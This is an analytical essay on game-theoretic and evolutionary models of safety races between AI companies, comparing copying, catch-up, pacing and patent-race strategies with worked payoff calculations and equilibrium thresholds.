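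Both equilibria exist when *p* is between about 0.65 and 0.76. Below that range, CAS does better than CS against a CS rival. Above it, a company facing AU would rather fall behind than share the prize.

The first AU company to switch to CS loses only 3.8 points, and its rival would then earn more by switching too, since against a CS rival, CS earns 59 and AU earns 35.5. But the first company has to take that loss without knowing whether the other will follow.

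Two CAS companies at 0.7 also play Unsafe in every round and earn 20.4 each, but they can get out of mutual Unsafe play one at a time because each gains by switching to CS. If one switches for its next race, its expected payoff rises to 25.2, because its rival copies its opening Safe move and the two alternate from then on. The rival can then raise its own payoff from 56.6 to 59 by switching too.

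Fernández Domingos and Han treat AU and CAS as interchangeable here. They argue that every pairing of the two produces the same moves, so either all of these pairings are equilibria or none are. The all-or-none claim is correct at their three risk levels but not at 0.7, because only CAS responds to a rival that opens with Safe.

### Waiting until round five

Mutual CS is an equilibrium at 0.7 and 0.9 only if companies must choose among these four strategies. Suppose Company A plays Safe for four rounds and Unsafe after that, while Company B uses CS. The race cannot end before round 5, so A loses nothing by waiting. In round 5, A takes a half-step lead that B cannot win back.

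One race in five ends at that point, before B can respond. A has then played Unsafe in one round out of five, so at a maximum risk of 0.9 its setback risk is 18% and its expected payoff is 87.2. If the race goes on, A's risk rises with each round, but on average it still earns about 64.5, compared with 59 for staying safe. At a maximum risk of 0.7, the same plan earns about 75.6.

This plan beats CS at any maximum risk up to 0.99. It exploits the premises about future rounds and the cost of retaliation. A waits to play unsafe until the race may end before B can respond, and A keeps its lead if the race continues. Waiting also keeps A's share of unsafe rounds low, which reduces the only real penalty in the game. The result at 0.9 therefore shows that CS can withstand three simple alternatives, but not that it can withstand a rival that plans around the stopping rule.

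### When the loser can also suffer a setback

CS is the only equilibrium at a risk of 0.9 partly because the loser of the race faces no setback risk. A CS company loses to an AU rival and keeps its 16.6. If it had opened with Unsafe, it would have tied and shared the prize, but with a 90% chance of losing everything, its expected payoff would have been 6.8. As Fernández Domingos and Han explain, once the risk is high enough, deliberately staying behind is safer than winning.

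Real companies seem unlikely to have this protection, because a company that releases an untested product can face a lawsuit or a security breach whether or not it came first.

Suppose the loser faces a setback under the same formula as the winner, a variation that is not in the paper. In a nine-round race against AU, a CS company plays Unsafe in eight rounds, so at a maximum risk of 0.9 its setback risk is 80%. Its expected payoff falls from 16.6 to 3.3, and its average payoff over all race lengths is also about 3.3.

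| Payoff against an AU rival at *p* = 0.9 | Only winners and ties at risk | Loser also at risk |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| CS | **16.6** | 3.3 |
| AU or CAS | 6.8 | **6.8** |

AU is now the best reply to AU, so mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium again. It stays an equilibrium until the maximum risk reaches about 0.92, when a company does better by playing Safe throughout and losing the race. Mutual CAS does not become an equilibrium again at 0.9, because a company that switches to CS against a CAS rival still expects a payoff of about 19.7.

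Mutual CS also remains an equilibrium among the four strategies. A company that uses AU or CAS against a CS rival always wins or ties, so it was never exempt from the setback and its payoff does not change. Mutual safety is therefore stable at 0.9 with or without the exemption, but the exemption removes the unsafe equilibrium. Without the exemption, the range in which both equilibria exist runs from about 0.65 to 0.92, and a race at 0.9 becomes a larger version of the trap at 0.7, with each company getting 59 in one equilibrium and 6.8 in the other.

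In the earlier race model by Han and colleagues, a CS company that loses to AU is also spared AU's setback. They tested a different change, in which the rival loses a fraction of its payoff when the unsafe company has a setback. This made little difference when the final prize was much larger than the round payoffs, since a company that has lost such a prize has little left to lose. It mattered more in long races where the round payoffs dominate. With a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no monitoring, their formula shows that CS earns more than AU against an even mix of the two when the maximum risk exceeds 0.25. If the rival loses everything along with the unsafe company, that threshold rises to 0.5.

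The same change would make mutual Unsafe play an equilibrium in the shorter race at every maximum risk below 1, because a company could no longer escape the danger by letting its rival win. If a setback for the winner wiped out the loser too, a company facing AU would expect 5.4(1 − *p*) from AS and 16.6(1 − *p*) from CS. Two AU companies that face one common setback with probability *p* would still expect 68(1 − *p*) each.

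## Unsafe play as a response to falling behind

A company may also play Unsafe because it is behind, whatever its rival did last. Unlike copying the rival's previous move, this catch-up response depends on the gap between the companies. An Unsafe move takes a company half a step further than a Safe one, so if two companies started level, the gap between them is half the difference between their numbers of Unsafe moves.

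Under a catch-up rule, a company plays Unsafe when it is behind and Safe when it is level or ahead. The table compares this rule with copying. Each row gives a short history and Company A's next move under each rule.

| A's moves | B's moves | A's position | If A copies | If A catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | U | Half a step behind | U | U |
| S S | U S | Half a step behind | **S** | **U** |
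| U U | S U | Half a step ahead | **U** | **S** |
| U | U | Level | **U** | **S** |

In the second row, B played Unsafe once and then returned to Safe. A copying company returns to Safe too, but a catch-up company still has half a step to recover. In the third row, B has just played Unsafe but is still behind, so a catch-up company has no reason to respond.

Copying and the catch-up rule differ most when one company starts behind. If A starts three steps behind B, and B always plays Safe, a copying A also plays Safe for the whole race. Under the catch-up rule, A plays Unsafe six times in a row. A leader's promise to stay safe would therefore be enough to keep a copying company safe, but not one that is trying to catch up.

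When two companies start level, however, the catch-up rule handles mistakes much better than copying. If A plays Unsafe by mistake in round 3, B falls behind and plays Unsafe in round 4, while A, now ahead, plays Safe. The two are level again and both return to Safe. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 0.6, each company expects 56 instead of 59. With a 1% error rate, only about 2% of moves between two such companies are Unsafe in the long run, compared with half between two companies that copy.

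The outcome depends on what the companies do when they are level. Two companies that play Unsafe unless they are ahead will both play Unsafe from the first round, and neither will have a reason to stop because they stay level.

### Why the two responses are hard to tell apart

A rival's Unsafe move gives a CS company a move to copy and can make a catch-up company fall behind. Without errors, a catch-up company that starts level makes exactly the same moves as a CS company against AS, AU, CS and CAS. Against AU, for example, the CS company plays Unsafe to copy its rival and the catch-up company does so to recover half a step, but the two can't be told apart from the record.

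Fernández Domingos and Han included both the opponent's last move and the gap in their statistical analysis, and found that people responded to each. They warn that these are associations, not causal effects, because every move depends on the whole history before it. None of the four strategies in their model responds to the gap, which they list as a limitation.

An experiment can separate the two responses by assigning the gap instead of letting it develop. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did this in a laboratory race by varying whether players started ahead, behind or level. A player who starts behind is behind before its rival has moved. Players in this experiment chose how much to invest, not how safely to work, but the same design would suit a race in which they choose between Safe and Unsafe.

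### Laggards that give up

Economists have long studied whether falling behind makes a company try harder. Much of this work concerns patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery wins a patent. In many of the early models, the company that is behind gives up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out. Suppose the research is profitable for one company alone, but both lose money if both continue to the end. A company's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and the leader always has more experience than the follower. If both continue, the leader will be the first to reach the point where it expects a profit even with a rival in the race. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. Since both companies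 can foresee this, the follower quits at the start.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can jump ahead of the leader. In another version of the model, companies see each other's progress one period late and can advance zero, one or two steps per period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Companies that are level generally advance two steps per period, but a company that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one.

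A company one step behind can quit or chase. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the fast pace costs 10, the slow pace costs 4, and the leader is one step from the finish. The follower can tie, for an expected 50, only if it goes fast and the leader goes slowly. In equilibrium, the leader goes slowly 20% of the time, so the expected return from chasing equals its cost of 10, and the follower quits 88% of the time.

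Later models allowed for more uncertainty and found a similar but less extreme pattern. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race. In all of their simulations, a company that fell behind either cut its spending or left the race. If it caught up, both companies worked harder than before, because the former leader had more to lose and the former follower more to win.

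Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that real laggards often speed up. After Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. In Doraszelski's model, a company's past research keeps adding to its chance of discovery. A company with a large stock of knowledge can therefore spend less, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

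Laboratory evidence gives the older models limited support. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's theory in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie found that average effort was highest among players who were level, which fits the theory better.

Even if laggards do give up, they may not become safer. In a patent race, a discouraged company saves money by doing less research, but in a race where companies choose between Safe and Unsafe, it saves money by playing Unsafe.

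### Laggards that gamble

The company that is behind also risks less by playing Unsafe. Suppose Company A is one step ahead of Company B after eight rounds, having played Unsafe twice while B always played Safe, and the race ends after round 9. B can no longer catch up, and only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so an Unsafe move earns B an extra 1.4 at no risk. A will win whatever it does, but when the maximum risk is 0.6, playing Unsafe again would reduce its expected payoff from 96.5 to 90.2.

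Several contest models produce this pattern without exempting the loser. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. The model formalises the idea from sport that a losing team has nothing to lose. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson), patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

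A gamble can be the best choice for the company that is behind, even if it gives less progress on average than a safe move. In a made-up example that does not come from these papers, Company A leads Company B by two steps, each has one move left, and the winner gets 100. A safe move adds one step. A gamble has a 20% chance of adding four steps and otherwise puts the company out of the race, so it adds 0.8 steps on average.

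If A plays safe, B is certain to lose if it also plays safe but has a 20% chance of winning if it gambles, so gambling raises B's expected prize from 0 to 20. A does better by playing safe, which gives it at least an 80% chance of winning, compared with 20% if it gambles. If the two companies were level, neither would gamble, because gambling against a safe rival would cut a company's chance of winning from 50% to 20%.

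B gambles because a safe second place is worth nothing. If second place were worth 25, and a company whose gamble failed got nothing, B would prefer the safe move.

In Cabral's earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), the laggard also accepts lower expected progress, but for a different reason. If it follows the same path as the leader, the two tend to succeed or fail together, which preserves the gap, so it picks a less promising path whose results are less correlated with the leader's.

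Some models also combine giving up with gambling. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), companies can leave the race at any time, but a follower that is not far behind stays in, hoping that a risky move will let it catch up. If the move is no longer risky, a tiny lead is again enough to drive the rival out.

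The models therefore differ on how far behind the most dangerous companies are. If a company can leave the race, the greatest danger comes from followers close enough to have some hope of winning. A company far behind may be just as dangerous if it cannot leave, or if safety is only a cost to it.

### A leader that waits for its rival

In the models so far, the leader wants to keep its lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which the leader lets its rival catch up so that both can then slow down. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising AI companies would do this without government intervention, a question prompted by Dario Amodei's call that September for companies to pace AI development.

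Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the two capabilities and *X* the safety threshold. Two distances describe the race:

*D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*, how far the more advanced company is above the safety threshold

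*G* = |*A*₁ − *A*₂|, the gap between the companies

There is no danger while *D* is zero or negative. Above the threshold, a disaster arrives at the rate

*λ*(*D*) = *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*)

where *λ*₀ is a possible jump in risk at the threshold and *φ* starts at zero and never falls as *D* grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk continues even if the companies pause, for as long as existing capabilities remain above the threshold.

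Until a disaster occurs, company *i* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival and *α* is larger than *β*. A company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, and equal progress raises profits for both. Development costs nothing, and companies discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Most of the paper considers strategies that depend only on the two companies' capabilities and the safety threshold, so the companies respond to their current positions and never to each other's last move. Under the racing profile, both companies always race.

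| Company's position | What it does |
|---|---|
| Behind | Races until it catches up |
| Ahead | Races to a chosen distance above safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up |
| Level, below the threshold | Races up to it |
| Level, at the threshold | Advances with it at speed *g* |
| Level, slightly above it | Pauses until safety catches up |
| Level, far above it | Races |

The leader can choose a distance of zero and slow down at once, or an infinite distance and never slow down. If safety catches up with the leader before the follower does, the pause ends, and the leader advances with the threshold while the follower closes the gap.

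### When companies pace and when they race

Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and level companies at the threshold cannot sustain pacing |
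| Between the two limits | Both profiles are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

Racing companies advance faster than pacing ones by 1 − *g*. If both race, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so joint pacing is better when the hazard exceeds that amount. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. When the hazard is between these two amounts, both companies would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival will never slow down too.

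Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so both profiles are equilibria. The leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. The table gives the leader's expected payoff relative to its initial rate of profit. The first figure follows from their formula, and the other two come from their paper.

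| What happens | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader slows down, and both pace once the follower catches up | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| Leader slows down, but both race once the follower catches up | 0.340 |

The leader makes the same initial sacrifice in the first and third rows. Whether the sacrifice benefits the leader depends on what happens when the companies draw level.

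The pacing profile does not lead to pacing from every starting point. If the companies are already far above the threshold, pausing means a long period of lost growth during which a disaster can still happen. In this example, if the hazard were constant at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, companies level with each other would pause only if they were less than about 0.06 above it. Two racing companies cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time, so an agreement to pace could come too late.

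### Is catching up dangerous?

In this model, only the more advanced company's capability affects the hazard, so a follower can race at full speed without adding danger while it is behind. Catching up even makes pacing easier, because a leader is more willing to stop when the gap is small and joint pacing can begin soon. The follower adds danger if it keeps racing after it draws level.

In this model, a large lead gives the leader more reason to keep racing, since it would have to wait a long time for its rival to catch up. The follower never quits, because development is free and even the second-best company profits from becoming more capable. In patent-race models, by contrast, a follower that is far behind quits, and the leader can slow down.

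The claim that catching up is harmless rests on a strong assumption. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper by the same two economists, compares the risk to an unknown level of technology at which disaster strikes, so only the first company to reach that level matters, however close its rival is. This assumption fits the fear that people will lose control of a system more capable than any before it.

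The pacing model applies much less well to accidents caused by skipped tests. A second company that releases an untested product creates a second chance of an accident, even if its product is less advanced than the leader's. Companies in the pacing model choose only their speed, whereas a laggard in the race between Safe and Unsafe catches up by cutting its own precautions. The model therefore gives a reason to let laggards reach the leader's level, but not to let them do it with weaker safeguards.

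### Why faster safety progress may not stop a race

When safety progress is faster, companies give up less by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the racing equilibrium can persist even when safety can advance almost as fast as capability.

Suppose the hazard is *κD*, proportional to the distance above the threshold. As *g* approaches 1, racing gains very little speed over pacing, but racing companies also move away from the threshold very slowly. The benefit and the danger of racing shrink together, so the comparison does not shift in favour of pacing.

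The next table uses their formulas with the same values of *α*, *β* and *r*. Pacing is an equilibrium when *κ* is at least the value in the second column, and racing is an equilibrium when *κ* is at most the value in the third.

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing from *κ* = | Racing up to *κ* = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

At *κ* = 6, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the racing equilibrium. At *κ* = 3, the racing equilibrium remains as long as safety progress is slower than the maximum speed of development, so the companies still need some way to settle on pacing.

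This result depends on the hazard starting from zero at the threshold. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level when the leader crosses the threshold, racing remains dangerous however slowly the companies pull away. With a jump to 0.1 and *α* = 2, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.95. More patient companies and a higher hazard also favour pacing.

### Hidden progress

Everything so far assumes that each company can see its rival's capability, but AI companies often have unreleased internal models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, *L*, before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

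Here the companies do use reciprocity, because each paces only until it sees that the other has not. When the hazard is between the two limits, the threat to stop pacing works only if the delay in detecting cheating is short enough. With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09, because a company with less to fear from disaster needs less time to profit from cheating.

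Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, could track this progress from inside the companies.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to be cautious about partial transparency. In its model, a company that stops can never restart, so each wants its rival to stop first. Faster detection reduces what a company loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it.

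## How evolutionary models select safe or unsafe strategies

At a maximum risk of 0.7, two companies in the race can settle on mutual CS or mutual AU, and equilibrium analysis doesn't determine which. Evolutionary game theory is an attempt to determine this. It models a population of companies that copy strategies that seem to be working, rather than two companies that reason about each other, and calculates which strategy the population uses most of the time.

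### From payoffs to a long-run distribution

Han and colleagues start with a population of *Z* companies, usually 100, each with a fixed strategy for the whole race. A company's payoff is its average over races against all the others. Let Π_AB be what a company using strategy A earns against one using B. If *k* companies use A and the rest use B, an A company faces *k* − 1 others like itself and *Z* − *k* companies of the other kind:

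*P*_A(*k*) = [(*k* − 1)Π_AA + (*Z* − *k*)Π_AB] / (*Z* − 1)

Next, a randomly chosen company compares itself with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(*P*_other − *P*_own)])

This is the Fermi rule, named after a physics formula with the same form, and *β* is the selection strength. If *β* is zero, a company copies half the time regardless of payoffs. At 0.1, a common value in the paper, a company copies one that earns 1 more than itself 52% of the time, one that earns 10 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 50 more 99% of the time. Companies also sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own.

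Now and then a company adopts a strategy at random, which the models call a mutation. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy has either died out or taken over completely before the next one appears. The chance that a single A company ends up converting a population of B companies is the fixation probability of A:

*ρ* = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp[−*β* Σⱼ (*P*_A(*j*) − *P*_B(*j*))])

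Here *i* runs from 1 to *Z* − 1 and *j* from 1 to *i*. If both strategies always earn the same, every term in the outer sum is 1 and *ρ* is 1/*Z*, or 1% in a population of 100. In the same population with *β* = 0.1, a newcomer that always earns 1 more than the residents has a 9.5% chance of taking over, while one that always earns 1 less has about a 1 in 210,000 chance.

The population thus moves between uniform states (all AS, all AU and so on), and the fixation probabilities determine how often it makes each move. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

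With only two strategies there is a shortcut. Dividing one fixation probability by the other gives

*ρ*(A takes over B) / *ρ*(B takes over A) = exp[*β* Σₖ (*P*_A(*k*) − *P*_B(*k*))]

The sum covers every mix, from one A company to *Z* − 1 of them. In a large population it comes to about *Z*/2 × (Π_AA + Π_AB − Π_BA − Π_BB), so A takes over more easily than B when

Π_AA + Π_AB > Π_BA + Π_BB

In words, A earns more than B against an even mix of the two. A is then risk-dominant.

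The race from the experiment is an example, with results calculated here from its nine-round payoffs. If companies can choose only AS or AU and the maximum risk is 0.6, mutual AS and mutual AU are both equilibria. AS earns 59 against itself and 5.4 against AU, an average of 32.2. AU earns 48.6 against AS and 27.2 against itself, an average of 37.9. AU is therefore risk-dominant, even though each company earns more than twice as much under mutual AS as under mutual AU. AS becomes risk-dominant only when the maximum risk exceeds about 0.66.

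### What "evolution" means for companies

Biologists developed these methods in the 1970s to explain why fighting animals often hold back, and in their models a high payoff means more offspring. The same mathematics applies to companies, where a strategy spreads when other companies adopt it, even if no company goes bankrupt. A mutation is then a company trying something without evidence that it works. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), a short summary of the approach, describes a population of 100 development teams, which could be companies or nations.

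The analogy is loose in several places. A company can often see how well a rival is doing but not which rule the rival follows. A low selection strength accounts for some of this uncertainty. It is harder to account for the small number of companies at the frontier of AI, which may run the most important race only once. A stationary distribution describes a population that has raced and imitated for so long that its starting point no longer matters, whereas Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, expect small changes in incentives or regulation to have large, history-dependent effects on AI development.

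The results are best read as showing whether imitation pushes companies toward safe or unsafe strategies. They do not predict what share of actual AI companies will skip their safety tests.

### The 2019 race model

In the model by Han and colleagues, a company that always plays Safe needs *W* rounds to finish the race. Unsafe work is *s* times as fast, so AU finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The other parameters are much as in the later experiment, with a benefit *b* to share in each round, a safety cost *c*, a prize *B* for the first to finish and a maximum risk *p*. The model also includes a chance that unsafe work is detected in each round, which is zero in the calculations below.

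With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the round payoffs are the same as in the experiment. The next table combines them with the prize and shows the average payoffs per round.

| | against AS | against AU | against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | *B*/2*W* + 1 | 0.6 | *B*/2*W* + 1 |
| **AU** | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + 2) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + 2 + 0.4*s*/*W*) |
| **CS** | *B*/2*W* + 1 | 2 − 1.4*s*/*W* | *B*/2*W* + 1 |

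Two details of this table strongly affect the results. The first is the *s* in front of *B* in AU's row. AU finishes in fewer rounds, so the same prize is worth more per round. That makes sense if a company that finishes early can start another race, but two AU companies in the later experiment had no such advantage because their races lasted as long as anyone else's.

The second is that CS's payoff against AU contains no (1 − *p*), because the model spares a losing CS company any setback.

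### Short races

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is far larger than what a company can earn in a single round. These earnings then hardly matter, and leaving them out gives two simple thresholds.

Mutual Safe play pays more than mutual Unsafe play when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

For AS to be risk-dominant over AU, it must earn more against an even mix of both. AS gets half the prize against itself and nothing against AU. AU gets the whole prize against AS and half against itself, three times as much in total, and gets it *s* times as fast:

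*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/2*W*, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide the range of risk into three zones, which Han and colleagues named.

| Maximum risk | Zone | Better for the companies | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Innovation | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Compliance | Safe | Safe |

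The dilemma zone contains two games. Below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67, a company facing AS does better by playing AU, so the choice between AS and AU is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78 the choice is a stag hunt, but AU still wins in the long run because AS does so badly against AU. This split follows from the payoffs above, but Han and colleagues do not make it.

Adding CS moves neither threshold. Like AS, CS gets half the prize against itself and none against AU, and the round payoff it saves by copying AU is too small to matter. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, with a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round to a Safe company that wins it alone, while copying AU raises a CS company's round payoff only from 0.6 to about 2. Without monitoring, AS becomes risk-dominant over AU at 0.775 in that example, and CS does at 0.769.

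The lower threshold is less robust than the upper one because it depends entirely on the value of finishing sooner. If companies compared their total earnings per race instead of per round, two AU companies would split the same prize as two AS companies but also risk losing it. In a short race, mutual Safe play would be better at any maximum risk above zero, and the innovation zone would disappear. AS and CS would become risk-dominant at 2/3. The later experiment is close to this version, with thresholds of 0.13 for mutual safety and 0.66 for AS against AU.

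### More than two companies

The dilemma grows with the number of competitors. Suppose *N* companies race at once, and CS plays Unsafe whenever anyone in its group did so in the previous round. The first threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*, because adding competitors shrinks each company's share of the prize equally whether they all play Safe or all play Unsafe.

The second threshold rises. A Safe company gets a share of the prize, 1/*N*, only if the whole group is safe. An AU company always gets a share, and the fewer other AU companies there are, the larger that share is. Adding up AU's shares over all possible groups gives

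*H*_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

The safe strategies are therefore risk-dominant when 1/*N* > (1 − *p*)*sH*_N, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(*NH*_N*s*)

| Number of companies | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe strategies spread above | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

With five companies, unsafe play spreads unless a company that always plays Unsafe (AU) has at least a 94% chance of losing everything. A single AU company is enough to take the prize from all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

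### Long races

In a very long race, the prize is worth almost nothing per round and the round payoffs decide the outcome. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no monitoring, the same comparisons give these thresholds:

| Comparison | Condition | Maximum risk above |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Safe play pays more than mutual Unsafe play | 1 > 2(1 − *p*) | 0.5 |
| AS is risk-dominant over AU | 1 + 0.6 > (1 − *p*)(2.4 + 2) | 0.64 |
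| CS is risk-dominant over AU | 1 + 2 > (1 − *p*)(2 + 2) | 0.25 |

The last two rows differ mainly because AS earns 0.6 against AU, while CS earns 2. That difference of 1.4 was trivial compared with the prize in a short race, but here it is larger than what a company earns in a round of mutual Safe play.

The next table uses Han and colleagues' full payoffs, with a prize of 10,000, to show how long a race must be before copying makes a difference.

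| Rounds | Prize per round | Mutual safety is better above | AS beats AU above | CS beats AU above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The AS threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.64, while the CS threshold falls by two thirds. At about 9,100 rounds, the CS threshold drops below the level at which mutual safety becomes beneficial. At that length, the prize is worth about 1.1 per round, roughly as much as a round of mutual Safe play.

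Whether a race is long or short depends on the size of the prize relative to the number of rounds. A market in which companies earn most of their money along the way, from one product after another, is a long race even if it moves quickly. Companies competing for permanent control of a technology are in a short race, even if it takes years.

Between 0.5 and 0.64, both companies do better if both play Safe. AS alone would lose out to AU, but CS keeps AU from taking over, so copying has the effect its defenders hope for. Below 0.5, the effect of copying is harder to judge as good or bad.

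### Can a long race be too safe?

When the maximum risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, CS is risk-dominant over AU even though two AU companies earn more than two CS companies. Han and colleagues conclude that promoting risk-taking is the way to raise social welfare in long races with this level of risk. The abstract of the 2020 journal version of their paper contrasts this with short races.

The gap can be much wider with more companies. With five companies, *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, their formulas give mutual Safe play a higher payoff than mutual Unsafe play only above a maximum risk of 0.83, because each company gets 1.2 of the shared benefit and spends 1 of that on safety. In the same group, CS beats AU from a maximum risk of 0.17 upwards.

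This finding depends on the exemption for CS. A company that plays Unsafe in almost every round of a very long race should face almost the same setback risk as AU. With that risk included, the condition for CS to beat AU becomes

1 + 2(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.5

When CS shares its AU rival's setback, CS starts to beat AU at the same threshold at which mutual safety becomes better than mutual Unsafe play. CS therefore no longer beats AU where mutual Unsafe play is better. Han and colleagues describe this as a benefit of shared risk because it allows more innovation.

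Whether safe or unsafe play is better also depends on what counts as welfare. The model defines welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out customers, bystanders and the public. At a maximum risk of 0.4, two AU companies expect 1.2 per round each and two CS companies get 1, so unsafe play is better by 0.2. Each AU company has a 40% chance of a setback, in which it loses 2 per round. If outsiders lost just a quarter of that amount in every setback, their expected loss would cancel the gain. At any maximum risk between 0.25 and 0.5, mutual Safe play is at least as good as mutual unsafe play if outsiders lose at least as much as the company does.

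Outsiders might also benefit from getting new products sooner, and counting that benefit would favour unsafe play. However, the long-race condition includes no benefit from speed, even for the companies, because two equally fast companies split the same market whatever their speed. What Han and colleagues call speedy innovation is here just the safety cost of 1 per round that each company avoids. That saving would be an odd reason to encourage risk-taking in a real industry.

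### Cycles across generations

A population can also cycle between strategies. In a very long race with a maximum risk of 0.4, CS takes over from AU fairly easily. Once AU is gone, AS earns as much as CS, so the population can drift from CS to AS by chance, which lets AU take over again.

The next table gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of 100, calculated with Han and colleagues' method, a selection strength of 0.1 and no monitoring.

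| Change | Going round the cycle | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| AU to CS | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| CS to AS | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AS to AU | 4.7% | 0.03% |

In the long run, this population spends 73% of its time in CS, 14% in AU and 13% in AS. If CS companies face the normal setback risk when they play Unsafe, CS has only a 0.7% chance of taking over from AU, and the population spends 76% of its time in AU.

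*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) describes the same cycle in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The population moves from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which a player who switches to any other strategy does worse, but the population can still spend almost all of its time playing tit-for-tat.

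This generational cycle differs from an echo, although unsafe play comes and goes in both. An echo occurs within one race, and neither company changes its rule. In the cycle, companies across the population replace one strategy with another after many races. The cycle may include no echoes, because two CS companies that make no mistakes never play Unsafe.

Echoes can speed up the cycle, though. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, slightly higher than the chance for a strategy with no advantage. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, unconditional cooperators invade easily because they never retaliate, while a mistake between two tit-for-tat players can set off long rounds of retaliation that lower their payoffs. Echoes therefore favour players who abandon retaliation,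 and this makes defection profitable.

Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, then added mistakes and a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the payoff was high enough and otherwise changes it. Constant defection won when the benefit of cooperation was low, and win-stay, lose-shift won when it was high. Tit-for-tat never won, but its presence lowered the benefit that win-stay, lose-shift needed to win.

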